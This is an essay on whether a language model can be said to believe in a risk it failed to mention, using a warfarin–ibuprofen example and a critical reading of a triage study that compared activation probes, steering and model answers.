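# Dispositional, tacit and occurrent belief applied to information inside language models

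## What it means to ask whether a model believed a risk it never mentioned

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can carry information that a situation is dangerous and still give an answer that doesn't mention the danger. Whether the model believed there was a danger depends on what a belief is, which philosophers dispute, and on which of several kinds of belief the question is about.

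The warfarin case is a constructed example used throughout. A patient tells a chatbot that she has a headache and takes warfarin, a drug that thins the blood. She asks what dose of ibuprofen to take. The model gives the usual adult dose without mentioning that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. That warning is very common in the medical writing that models train on. Suppose the model would have told her about the bleeding risk immediately if she had asked whether the two drugs are safe together. Then it had the information in some form when it gave the dose, but it is much less clear that it believed she was at risk.

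### Where the information could be

A model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that the model uses a sequence of tokens to compute a probability for each token that might come next, P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}). The system picks a likely token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, so the answer grows one token at a time. The context window is the text the model can take in at once. In the warfarin case, it holds the patient's message, any instructions the chatbot's operator placed before it, and the answer so far.

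A model's weights are the numbers that training fixes, and they are the same for every user. Its activations are the numbers it computes from the weights while processing a given text. Each token starts as a generic list of numbers, and layer by layer the model mixes in information from the surrounding tokens, so the numbers for "ibuprofen" can differ when "warfarin" appears earlier in the message. Before answering, many recent models also generate reasoning text, which the user may or may not see.

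The warning could therefore lie in the weights, in the activations or in the text. Training can leave the general fact about warfarin and ibuprofen in the weights, but nothing about this patient, who was not in the training data. The model can conclude that *she* may bleed only by combining the general fact with her message, and that conclusion can exist only in the activations or in the text. The reasoning text might mention the bleeding while the answer omits it. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the content of such text can be surprisingly uncorrelated with whether the final answer is correct, so a warning written there may have had little to do with the answer.

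Here, an "instance" means a model together with the particular text in its context window. One instance may have the patient's message with an instruction to keep answers short, while another has the same message with an instruction to answer as a pharmacist would. The two instances may treat the risk quite differently even though they share the same weights.

Researchers can look for information in a model's activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property off them. For the warfarin case, they could collect many messages, some naming a dangerous pair of drugs and some a harmless pair, record the model's activations on each, train the probe to tell them apart, and test it on new messages. High accuracy would show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations. In one experiment that Millière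 and Buckner describe, erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations damaged its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects, which is strong evidence that the model had been relying on that information. In a related technique called steering, researchers change the activations along a chosen direction and see whether the output changes. If a push in the "dangerous pair" direction made the bleeding warning appear, that would show that the direction can affect the answer, but not that it affected the answer the patient actually got.

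### Kinds of belief

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be so, whether or not one is thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous, though the thought comes to mind only now and then. When the thought is active in his mind, his belief is occurrent. The rest of the time he still holds the belief, much as one holds a memory, and it is dispositional. Judgment, which is closely tied to occurrent belief, is the event of taking a proposition to be true rather than merely entertaining it. Harry can read and understand the sentence "plaid ties are elegant" without judging it to be true.

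A tacit belief is one that a person is said to hold because it follows easily from what she has stored, though she never stored or considered it. Someone who has learned that there are eight planets tacitly believes that there are fewer than eleven, fewer than twelve, and so on for every larger number. Her memory is unlikely to contain a separate entry for each of these beliefs.

A disposition to believe is weaker still, because the person doesn't yet have the belief and is only ready to form it on considering the matter. For example, if you ask a man at his desk whether his left shoe is tighter than his right, he will notice how his feet feel and form a belief he didn't have a moment earlier.

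The border between what a person tacitly believes and what they could merely work out is not sharp. On a common account, a tacit belief must be swiftly derivable from something stored, and swiftness comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Some inner states, called subdoxastic states, carry information but are too cut off from reasoning and report to be beliefs at all. For example, the human visual system computes depth partly from small differences between the images in the two eyes, but nobody can report those differences or reason from them.

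In the warfarin case, what the model believed depends on where the information was and whether the model could use it. If the activations carried the content that this patient may bleed, in a form the model could use, the instance may have had an occurrent belief about her. If the general fact was stored in the weights and nothing in her message activated it, the model had at most a dispositional belief that the two drugs are dangerous together. About the patient herself, it would then have had either a tacit belief or only a disposition to believe, depending on how short the step is from the stored fact to her situation. If a probe could detect the danger in the activations but the model could not draw on it in any later inference or report, the state would look subdoxastic.

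### What makes any state a belief

Sorting beliefs into kinds takes for granted that the states in question are beliefs, and the theories of belief disagree about what that requires.

Representationalism is the theory that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right causal role. The representation must be available for drawing conclusions and deciding what to do. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the version that researchers apply to language models, which requires a state that carries information, has content that can be true or false, can have effects, and plays a certain role in how the system functions. A representationalist would investigate the warfarin case with probes and steering. Some who take this approach, such as Goldstein and Levinstein, also require the model to have dispositions to act. One reason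 to doubt that models meet this requirement is that their answers are unstable when a prompt is reworded.

Dispositionalism is the theory that to believe something is to have the dispositions typical of believing it, whatever the inner mechanism. These include assenting when asked, showing surprise if the thing turns out false, drawing the obvious conclusions, and relying on it in one's plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if no one knows what is inside his head. Sometimes a subject has only some of the dispositions. A small child who has learned to say "Daddy is a doctor", with little grasp of what doctors are, half believes it at best. Philosophers speak of an in-between case when the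 dispositions are so mixed that neither "believes" nor "does not believe" is quite right. The model in the warfarin case may be one, because it would explain the risk if asked but gives the dose without mentioning it when not asked.

Interpretationism is the theory that a system has the beliefs that best predict and make sense of its behaviour. Its best-known defender, Daniel Dennett, calls this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. If Heddy boards up her windows and stocks up on provisions, the belief that a hurricane may be coming makes sense of both actions. On Dennett's view, having that belief is nothing more than fitting such a pattern of behaviour. He accepts that a good enough chess computer would therefore have beliefs.

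On all of these theories, a model's failure to mention a risk is not enough to show whether it believed the risk existed. What a believer does also depends on its other beliefs and its desires, or on whatever plays those roles in a model. A person who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she minds getting wet, and a Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong had strong reason not to say so. Similarly, a chatbot trained to answer briefly might leave out a warning that it would otherwise give.

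Dispositional belief, which is one kind of belief, is easily confused with dispositionalism, which is a theory of what all belief is. A representationalist can accept dispositional beliefs as representations stored in memory until something retrieves them. A strict dispositionalist may have trouble with occurrent belief, since a passing thought can express a pattern of dispositions without being one. Some philosophers also use "dispositional" for beliefs that are tacit in this terminology.

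Philosophers usually treat knowledge as a kind of belief, so a model with no belief about the bleeding did not know about it either. Blame for an omission is usually thought to require some awareness of what was at stake, so whether the model had the belief also affects whether it can fairly be blamed for not mentioning the risk. *Are language models rational?* (2024) considers an argument that infers belief from knowledge, on which a model has beliefs because it knows that Paris is the capital of France. The paper calls this argument too simple to be persuasive, because whether a model has any internal states that are beliefs is what is in dispute.

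### The word "belief" applied to a model

In what follows, "belief" leaves open whether a model is conscious. Philosophers have coined terms for much the same purpose. In a November 2023 post on how people will decide that language models have beliefs, Eric Schwitzgebel uses "belief*" for a belief-like state that a model has if it meets certain conditions, whether or not it has experiences. David Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a system that believes it. Interpretationists define belief itself in the same way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term and takes no stand on whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Quasi-beliefs can still explain what a model does. If it quasi-believes that a certain solution would help most, and quasi-desires to help, it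 will, other things being equal, give that solution.

Saying that a model has quasi-beliefs leaves open whether it has real ones, but a reader may take it to mean that the model has only imitation beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the term applies too widely, since ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. Congdon thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has a quasi-belief or a real one. He is surely right about the warfarin case, at least if anyone wants to say that the model knew.

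Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, doubts that the word "belief" applies to language models at all. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he separates the bare model, which only assigns probabilities to continuations, from the dialogue system built around it. If a bare model completes "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi", then on his account it has registered which word is likely to follow, which is different from knowing where Burundi is. The model also completes "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little", where there is no fact to know. A bare model can encode knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but no one thinks an encyclopedia believes what is printed in it. He thinks that talking about the whole system's beliefs is at least not a category mistake, but that a simple question-answering system still doesn't have beliefs, because belief requires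 the ability to revise what one holds in light of evidence from the world.

Readers took this for the claim that language models are nothing but next-token predictors. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects that reading and says he was writing about how words are used. We ordinarily apply "belief" to creatures who can be asked whether a pot is full of water and can go and look. The word needs more caution the less a system resembles those creatures, and less caution as the system gains vision, tools such as web search, or a body. By that measure, the warfarin case needs more detail about what the chatbot can do. "Belief" would fit a chatbot that could look up the two drugs in an interaction database, and change its answer based on what it found, better than one that could only continue the text.

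In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply to arguments meant to debunk talk of minds in language models. One such argument holds that beliefs are superfluous because next-token prediction fully explains what a model says. This works only if the next-token explanation competes with the explanation in terms of beliefs and is the better of the two. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt both claims. Explaining a person's behavior by their neurons does not usually rule out explaining it by what they thought, and a debunker would need to show why models are different. The next-token explanation also fits any output. "It predicted the next token" accounts equally well for a dose given with a warning and a dose given without one, so it does not help predict which the patient will get.

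A system can have an ability and still fail at an easy task that calls for it. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark often answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. Such cases weaken another debunking argument, which holds that a system that really had an ability would not fail on easy variants of the same task. A single missing warning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the belief. It would be stronger evidence if the model left the risk out in case after case, whatever the wording.

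Shanahan argues that a system that cannot check its words against the world lacks something belief requires, not that beliefs are superfluous, so part of this argument does not apply to him. Grzankowski and colleagues answer arguments like his by saying that anyone who asserts such a requirement has to defend it, and that cognitive science is too young for anyone to say with confidence what is necessary for what. That is fair, but it shifts the burden of proof without meeting it. They propose that some plausible accounts of belief require very little, including the representationalist account of the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A system that meets Fodor's conditions has what they call an "F-belief", a lean but real mental state that may lack much of what comes with belief in people. They are more cautious about consciousness, which requires more. Their argument does not show that any model has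 F-beliefs. A model would have one about the patient's risk only if some state inside it had that content and played the role of a belief in producing what it did, which has to be determined by experiment.

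## When information encoded inside a model is a belief

The experiment closest to the warfarin case is a study of medical triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need help. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 400 short messages and notes about patients. By their count, the model flagged fewer than half of the dangerous cases, yet a probe on its activations separated dangerous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly. They conclude that the model had near-perfect knowledge of the hazards and failed to act on it. The activations clearly carried information about hazards, but it is much less certain that this information amounted to knowledge, or even to belief.

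### Hazards that a probe found and the model missed

A physician wrote half of the 400 cases, and the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians labelled 144 cases as hazards and 256 as benign. The hazards ranged from severe allergic reactions to problems with taking prescribed drugs. Nine were drug interactions and seven involved an over-the-counter medicine that was unsafe for the patient, and the warfarin case would fit either group.

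The main model was Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small, openly available model from Alibaba. Its instructions were to act as a triage assistant for a care coordinator, assess whether each message contained a hazard, and recommend what to do. Unlike in the warfarin case, then, the model was asked about danger. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "call 911" or "contact your provider" and counted a hazard as detected if it found one. By this count, the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and raised a false alarm on 40 of the 256 benign cases.

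At each of the model's 28 layers, Basu and colleagues averaged the activations over all the input tokens and trained a probe to predict the physicians' label from that average. They trained on four fifths of the cases and tested on the remaining fifth, rotating until every case had been tested. The best probe, at layer 23, reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.982. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hazard case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign case, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

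The researchers then tried to make the model report the hazards it had missed. Their most successful method took the model's average activations on the 65 detected hazards, subtracted its average activations on the 79 missed ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it wrote its answer. At standard strength, this corrected 5 missed hazards and lost 5 that the model had detected. A random direction did about the same, correcting 7 and losing 7. At ten times the standard strength, the method corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards (24%) and lost 4 of the 65 detected ones. The researchers ran out of computing time before trying a random direction at that strength. At five times the standard strength, a random direction corrected 3 and lost 9, so the direction they chose probably had some effect of its own.

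Another method used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into separate features. It found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but forcing the 20 strongest to the level typical of detected hazards corrected no missed hazards and lost no detected ones. A second model, Steerling-8B, was also tested. Its computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down, and it detected 51 of the 144 hazards. On the physician-written cases, switching off its hazard-related concepts worked best, correcting 17 of 85 missed hazards but losing 25 of 47 detected ones. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29.

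### How much of this is knowledge

Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. They subtract the share of hazards that the model reported, 0.451, from the probe's AUROC, 0.982. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the share reported depends on how readily the model raises an alarm, while AUROC does not depend on any single cut-off. A model that raised an alarm for every message would report 100% of hazards. A fairer comparison is how many of all 400 cases each sorted correctly. The model sorted 281 correctly (70%) and the best probe about 385 (96%), a gap of 26 points.

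Part of that gap comes from how the researchers counted. Their list of phrases included "call your doctor" and "contact your provider", but the model was writing to a care coordinator, so it often recommended contacting the patient's healthcare provider, which was not on the list. A refined list raises the number of reported hazards from 65 to 105 out of 144, or 73%. The model had therefore recommended urgent action in 40 of the 79 cases that the first count treated as missed.

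This matters for the steering results too. The steering direction came from comparing detected hazards with missed ones, and about half of the "missed" ones were hazards the model had reported in other words. The direction may therefore partly reflect the choice of wording. A steered answer that only changed "the patient's provider" to "your provider" would have counted as a corrected error. Basu and colleagues correctly point out that the same phrase list was applied to steered and unsteered answers, but that doesn't rule out the possibility that steering changed only the wording in some answers.

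The probe may also have had help from the way the cases were put together. Hazards make up 132 of the 200 physician-written cases (66%) but only 12 of the 200 real messages (6%). A probe that could tell only which half a case came from, perhaps by its length or style, would therefore do well. Suppose it called every physician-written case a hazard and every real message benign. For a yes-or-no rule like this, AUROC is the average of the share of hazards it flags and the share of benign cases it leaves alone:

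(132/144 + 188/256) / 2 = (0.917 + 0.734) / 2 ≈ 0.83

On the same scale, the model's own answers score (65/144 + 216/256) / 2 ≈ 0.65. The probes' scores in the table below come from Basu and colleagues, and the other figures are calculated from their case counts.

| Way of sorting the 400 cases | Sorted correctly | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's answers, by the original phrase list | 70.3% | 0.65 |
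| Calling every physician-written case a hazard | 80.0% | 0.83 |
| Probe on the earliest layer | 95.5% | 0.96 |
| Probe on the best layer | 96.3% | 0.98 |

The best probe must do more than tell the two halves apart, because that rule alone gets 80 cases wrong and the probe got only about 15 wrong. But those errors could include all 12 of the real hazards, so the probe's overall accuracy does not show that it works on messages patients actually wrote. A separate score for each half would help settle this.

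The results from the early layers are a bigger problem for the claim that the model knows. Probes scored above 0.95 at every layer, including the earliest, where the model has barely begun to combine information from different tokens. At that point the average over tokens is close to a summary of which words the message contains, and words like "overdose" are strong evidence of a hazard. The best probe sorted only three more cases correctly than the probe on the earliest layer, so almost all the information the probe needed seems to have been in the text before the model had done much processing. A classifier given only how often each word appears in a message might do nearly as well, and comparing it with the probes would show how much the model's own processing added.

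Basu and colleagues go further and write that the model "knows that it knows", because its activations also differed between hazards it detected and hazards it missed, with an AUROC of 0.81. But the detected and missed hazards appeared in different messages, and some may have been more blatant than others, so the activations could differ even if the model represents nothing about its own knowledge.

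### The causal role that representationalism requires

Philosophers have long distinguished carrying information from representing something in the way a belief does. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give Fred Dretske's definition of carrying information, under which a state carries the information that something is so if, given the state and suitable background conditions, it is certain to be so. Other accounts require only that the state make it more probable, as smoke makes fire more probable. By this weaker standard, the hazard encoding (whatever the probe read from Qwen's activations) carries information about hazards, but so does the text of the patient's message.

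Representationalism has stricter requirements. In Jerry Fodor's version, a representation must help cause what the system does, and its effects must make sense as reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the causal part with Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. Probes could still tell from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. This alone didn't show that the model represented the board, because its activations might have contained only the list of moves, and the probes might have learned the rules during their own training and worked out the board themselves. So the researchers edited the activations that the probes read as the colour of a square. The model's next moves changed to fit the edited board, which showed that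 it had been using the representation.

The same doubt applies to the hazard probe, which may have learned from the physicians' labels which words go with danger. The evidence does not include an edit like the one on the Othello board. In the warfarin case, that would mean removing a state with the content that this patient may bleed and checking whether the model's answers changed in sensible ways.

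Representationalists have reason to think some models will pass such tests. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that training a system to predict text does not prevent it from tracking truth as a means to that end. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans came to track truth on at least some subjects as a by-product. Similarly, a model that represented which drugs are dangerous together would predict medical writing better.

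Looking inside a model also avoids some of the difficulty of judging it by its behavior. You can find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely by offering her a dollar if the first is true or a dollar if the second is, and seeing which bet she takes. This method fails with a model, which cannot collect the money and may not care about it. But researchers can read and edit any of a model's activations, which they cannot do with a brain. Representationalists also trace a believer's many dispositions to a single inner state, which they think a theory based on dispositions alone cannot do.

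### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling a representation in a model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They are looking for some internal way of tagging a sentence as true or false that the model uses to generate text. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

The hazard probe was trained to recognise a kind of message, and a model can represent a message as being about danger without taking it to be true that anyone is in danger. The label "hazard" is also far less specific than the belief at issue in the warfarin case. Because the probe was trained on allergic reactions, overdoses and privacy problems together, it can show at most that a message calls for action, not that the model represented bleeding.

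The accuracy criterion requires the probe's readings to be mostly correct on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. For example, a probe for truth should give "true" for "Paris is the capital of France" and "false" for "Penguins can fly". Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well at its tasks. The hazard encoding scores highly on accuracy, although the doubts about the two sources of cases apply to this result.

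But a probe can be accurate without detecting truth. Researchers have to test probes on settled facts, which also tend to be widely believed and easy to check online, so a probe may pick up one of those properties instead. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that had scored over 80% on common facts and found that the test sentences included no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. Later researchers have tried to build probes that avoid this failure. A similar check on the hazard probe would use messages that contain alarming words but describe no danger, such as "I stopped taking warfarin last year. How much ibuprofen can I take for a headache?"

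Coherence requires the readings to fit together as beliefs should. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same situation, so they should get the same reading. If "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" are both read as true, the sentence joining them with "and" should be too. If the readings are degrees of confidence, they should roughly obey the laws of probability.

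In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used probes that sort statements into true, false and neither to test whether the probabilities they read from 12 models were coherent. They compared the probabilities for separate statements with those for conditional statements of the form "Given x, P". The probabilities were rarely perfectly coherent, but small adjustments usually made them so. The median adjustment was between 0.015 and 0.062 on a probability scale, depending on the subject. Some of this coherence may come from the probes, because the researchers trained them on consistent labels.

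They also measured how well a belief holds up alongside everything else the model has not ruled out. If a model finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief that Oslo is in Norway is fragile, however confident it looks in isolation. They define the stability of a belief P as

stability(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

Here x ranges over the other statements that the probe does not classify as false, Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the lowest probability of any statement that the probe classifies as believed. The median across models was 0.88 for the locations of cities but only 0.71 for claims about what treats a given medical condition. Of two beliefs that looked equally strong in isolation, the less stable one usually changed more when someone challenged the model in conversation. A model's medical beliefs may therefore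 be easier to change than its beliefs about geography.

Basu and colleagues did not test whether the hazard encoding is coherent. If it is about the danger of these two drugs, it should still be present when the patient uses their brand names, Coumadin and Advil, or mentions them in a different order. A probe for truth should also label "ibuprofen is safe for this patient" false whenever it labels "ibuprofen could make this patient bleed" true.

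Uniformity requires that the same method of reading work across different subjects. A direction in the activations that separates true from false statements about cities should do the same for statements about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence that this doesn't always happen. In experiments by Marks and Tegmark, the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, because researchers who had to find a new direction for every subject could not use a probe to learn anything they didn't already know. A model that tracks truth differently for different subjects might still have beliefs in some sense.

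One could test whether the hazard encoding is uniform by training a probe on obstetric emergencies and checking whether it detects a drug interaction. Basu and colleagues trained and tested their probe on all 18 categories of hazard mixed together, so its high score doesn't show whether a probe trained on one category would work on another.

The remaining criterion, use, requires the model to draw on the representation as one draws on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a rainy day. The model recommends the umbrella because it will keep the person dry. If researchers then pushed its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity and the model recommended the newspaper instead, that would be evidence that it had been relying on the belief about umbrellas.

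The case for calling the hazard encoding a belief is weakest on whether the model uses it. The model failed to report some hazards that the probe could detect, and steering did little to change that. But the steering experiments tested use only indirectly, because Basu and colleagues steered along a direction that ran from missed hazards to detected ones, while the probe's direction ran from benign to hazardous. The similarity between the two directions was 0.50, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one. A direct test would erase the probe's own direction and check whether the model stopped reporting hazards that it had reported before. If it still reported them, it was not relying on what the probe had read.

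The sparse autoencoder's failure is hard to interpret because forcing random features had no effect on the results either. The intervention may have been too weak to affect the answers, whatever the model was relying on. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change.

A model computes its next word from the activations at the latest token, so information from earlier in the message can affect that word only if it reaches that token. The probe read an average over every token of the input, and could therefore have found information about the danger that the model never used in its answer.

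Tests of use are also difficult because what a model does depends on its aims as well as its beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model trying to tell the truth and one trying to deceive would both do better with more true beliefs, though they would behave quite differently. It can also be hard to see whether a model has used a piece of information. In the warfarin case, the model said nothing about bleeding, but information about the bleeding risk might still have led it to give a lower dose.

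Researchers have had better results with representations of truth. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four criteria using probes on the activations of whole layers and of single attention heads, which move information between tokens. In large models, the probes separated true from false statements well, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was moderate. Training probes on varied data produced directions that stayed consistent across subjects. The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard take the results to support ascribing beliefs to models on some of the less demanding philosophical theories.

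*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang, 2025) gives an example of a representation with a belief-like role in a specific task. Models in the experiments retracted a wrong answer only when their internal states indicated, during generation, that it was incorrect. Steering a model toward "incorrect" made it more likely to retract the answer and prompted further attempts to check it. Checking and retracting are both reasonable if you think you have made a mistake, so this is much closer to the role of a belief than anything Basu and colleagues found for hazards.

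*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that matching internal directions to beliefs is too fragile, and that researchers should ground their interpretations in behaviour. This objection is reasonable for the hazard probe, where the only behavioural evidence came from a search for key phrases. It is weaker against Yang's experiments, where the evidence for the belief includes several things the belief led the model to do.

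### Whether the encoding is a subdoxastic state

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argued that psychology should distinguish beliefs from other states that help to cause them, which he called subdoxastic. He thought that beliefs, unlike subdoxastic states, can become conscious and are inferentially integrated, meaning that they combine freely with our other beliefs to produce new ones.

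In a standard example, English speakers follow grammatical rules that most of them could not state. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule holds, then a rival theory is false. Her brain may use the rule every time she speaks, but that won't lead her to conclude that the rival theory is false. To draw that conclusion, she needs to believe that the rule holds, perhaps after studying the evidence like anyone else.

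A state can have one of Stich's two features without the other. A later discussion, also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes someone who can bring a rule of grammar to mind and would judge it to be true, but who never draws the conclusions that follow from it and her other beliefs. She seems to believe the rule but reason badly with it. If so, access matters more than integration in determining whether a state is a belief.

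Whether models are conscious is an open question, but researchers can test for the nearest thing to conscious access, which is whether a model can report what it represents. Qwen reported 105 of the 144 hazards by the refined count. If the encoding led to those reports, the model could use it to report at least some hazards. There is little evidence about whether Qwen could have reported the other 39, because its instructions asked broadly whether a message contained any hazard. The experiment did not follow up with a narrower question, such as whether a particular pair of drugs was safe together.

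Other experiments suggest that models often cannot report what influences them. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of options that differed on several graded attributes. They compared the attribute a model said had mattered most with what actually drove its choices, and found that models had limited access to the latter. Such a state affects what a model does, but the model cannot report it, much as speakers follow rules of grammar they cannot state.

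Inferential isolation needs a different test. Researchers could ask questions that don't mention the danger but whose answers depend on it. In the warfarin case, they could ask which of two patients a nurse should phone first, whether this patient can wait until her appointment next week, or which symptoms she should watch for. If erasing the encoding changed all of these answers in ways that fit the loss of that information, the encoding would be integrated with the rest of what the model represents. If erasing it changed only one narrow feature of the answers, such as their formality, the encoding would look subdoxastic.

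The hazard encoding might also affect nothing at all, and the study by Basu and colleagues does not rule this out. In that case it would not even be subdoxastic, because the states Stich called subdoxastic help to produce beliefs. It would be like the rings in a tree trunk, which carry information about the tree's age but which the tree does not use to keep track of it.

Someone who holds that the model believed there was a hazard can reply that a belief may be used in some contexts and blocked in others. A nurse who knows that warfarin and ibuprofen interact may forget to mention it at the end of a long shift, but we would still say she has a belief and not just a subdoxastic state. The linguist's grammar is different, because neither questioning nor rest would let her reason directly from the rule. On this view, a model's failure to use an encoding under one set of instructions does not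 show that the encoding is isolated, since the model might use it under another set.

The reply is good but incomplete, because it needs evidence that the same encoding is present in both contexts. If the patient asks whether the two drugs are safe together, her question may prompt the model to work out the danger afresh. The warning would show that the model could reach the right conclusion, but not what it represented when it gave the dose. Researchers would have to find the same encoding in both contexts and show that erasing it removes the warning in the context where the model gives one. It would also help to find what prevents the encoding from producing a warning in the other context. In the nurse's case, tiredness is a familiar explanation for why a belief had no effect.

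There is also a limit to how often a belief can be blocked. Goldstein and Levinstein think the instability of models' answers across prompts may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One reply they consider is that each session with a model produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. In the warfarin case, the instance answering a question about safety could then believe that the patient is at risk while the instance answering a question about the dose does not, even if a probe gave the same reading for both.

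## Occurrent belief: risks represented at the moment of answering

The model's belief that the patient might bleed was occurrent if it was active when the model gave the dose. Most beliefs are inactive at any given time. H. H. Price points out in *The Dispositional Analysis*, one of his Gifford lectures on belief, that if people believed only what was in their minds at the moment, they would lose most of their beliefs every time they fell asleep.

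### Active, available and conscious

In *Occurrent states*, Bartlett (2018) proposes that occurrent states are active states. Bartlett notes that philosophers often rely on the distinction between occurrent and non-occurrent states without explaining it in detail, and rejects two accounts that some of them assume. The first is that occurrent states are conscious states. The second is that non-occurrent states are dispositions and occurrent states are their manifestations, as the breaking of a glass manifests its fragility.

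A representation can be active without being available to reasoning and report. People with blindsight, for example, can guess an object's location better than chance while reporting no awareness of seeing it. Availability may also differ from consciousness, in the sense of there being something it is like to have the thought, and philosophers disagree about how the two are related.

"Occurrent" can therefore mean active, available or conscious, and each sense has a rough counterpart in a language model. An active representation is a pattern in the model's activations as it processes this patient's message. An available one is a pattern the model could put into words. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in a model, so the nearest observable counterpart to a conscious thought is a sentence in the model's reasoning text. The sentence states a whole proposition, and the model can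 return to it later, as a person can return to a conscious thought. But a model might write such a sentence without experiencing anything.

### Judgments and beliefs

Some philosophers deny that there are any occurrent beliefs. Price explains their view by comparing "believe" with "fear". A man who fears adders has a lasting disposition, and he also feels afraid when he meets one. "Fear" applies to both the disposition and the feeling, but on what Price calls the dispositional analysis, "believe" applies only to the disposition. Coming to believe something and ceasing to believe it are events, but the belief itself, like a taste for oysters, is not an event.

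Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, supports a similar division with cases where people act against their own sincere judgments. Ben reads in an email that the bridge he takes to work will be closed for a month, and he realises at once that he needs another route. Yet on each of the next two days he drives toward the closed bridge, and he forgets to allow extra time for the journey. Ben sincerely judged that the bridge was closed when he read the email, but he has only some of the dispositions typical of believing it. Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, therefore treats this as an in-between case of belief. If a judgment can occur while many of those dispositions are missing, then judging is not the same as believing. On this division, judgments are occurrent and beliefs are dispositional, so there are no occurrent beliefs.

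Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that Ben believes the bridge is closed. They hold that belief guides our thoughtful responses, which are sensitive to evidence and argument, and that something else guides our habits. It would be odd to call Ben ignorant or to try to persuade him that the bridge is closed. Schwitzgebel replies that we can also criticise Ben for stupidly thinking the bridge was still open, so our reactions to him are as mixed as his dispositions.

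A better answer is compatible with everything Schwitzgebel says about Ben. As Price reads him, the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite allowed that a person is now believing something if she is now entertaining it and is also disposed to act as if it were true. On this view, an occurrent belief is a dispositional belief whose content is currently in mind. Ben's case is not a counterexample, because it shows only that a judgment is not enough for belief, and Braithwaite also requires the dispositions.

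This is the most useful sense of "occurrent belief" for the warfarin case. The model had an occurrent belief about the danger only if a representation of the danger was active and the model was disposed to treat the danger as real. Without an active representation, it could still have had a dispositional belief. Schiller even argues, in *Phenomenal Dispositions*, that someone can believe something without being disposed to judge it true.

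### Entertaining a danger and accepting it

A juror who hears the prosecutor say that the defendant was at the scene entertains that claim before deciding whether to accept it. Philosophers have disagreed about what accepting a claim adds to entertaining it. Price reports that Locke and Newman thought it added an act of assent, while Hume thought that a believed proposition presents itself with more force. On the dispositional analysis, there is no further mental event, and the difference lies in what the person is disposed to do.

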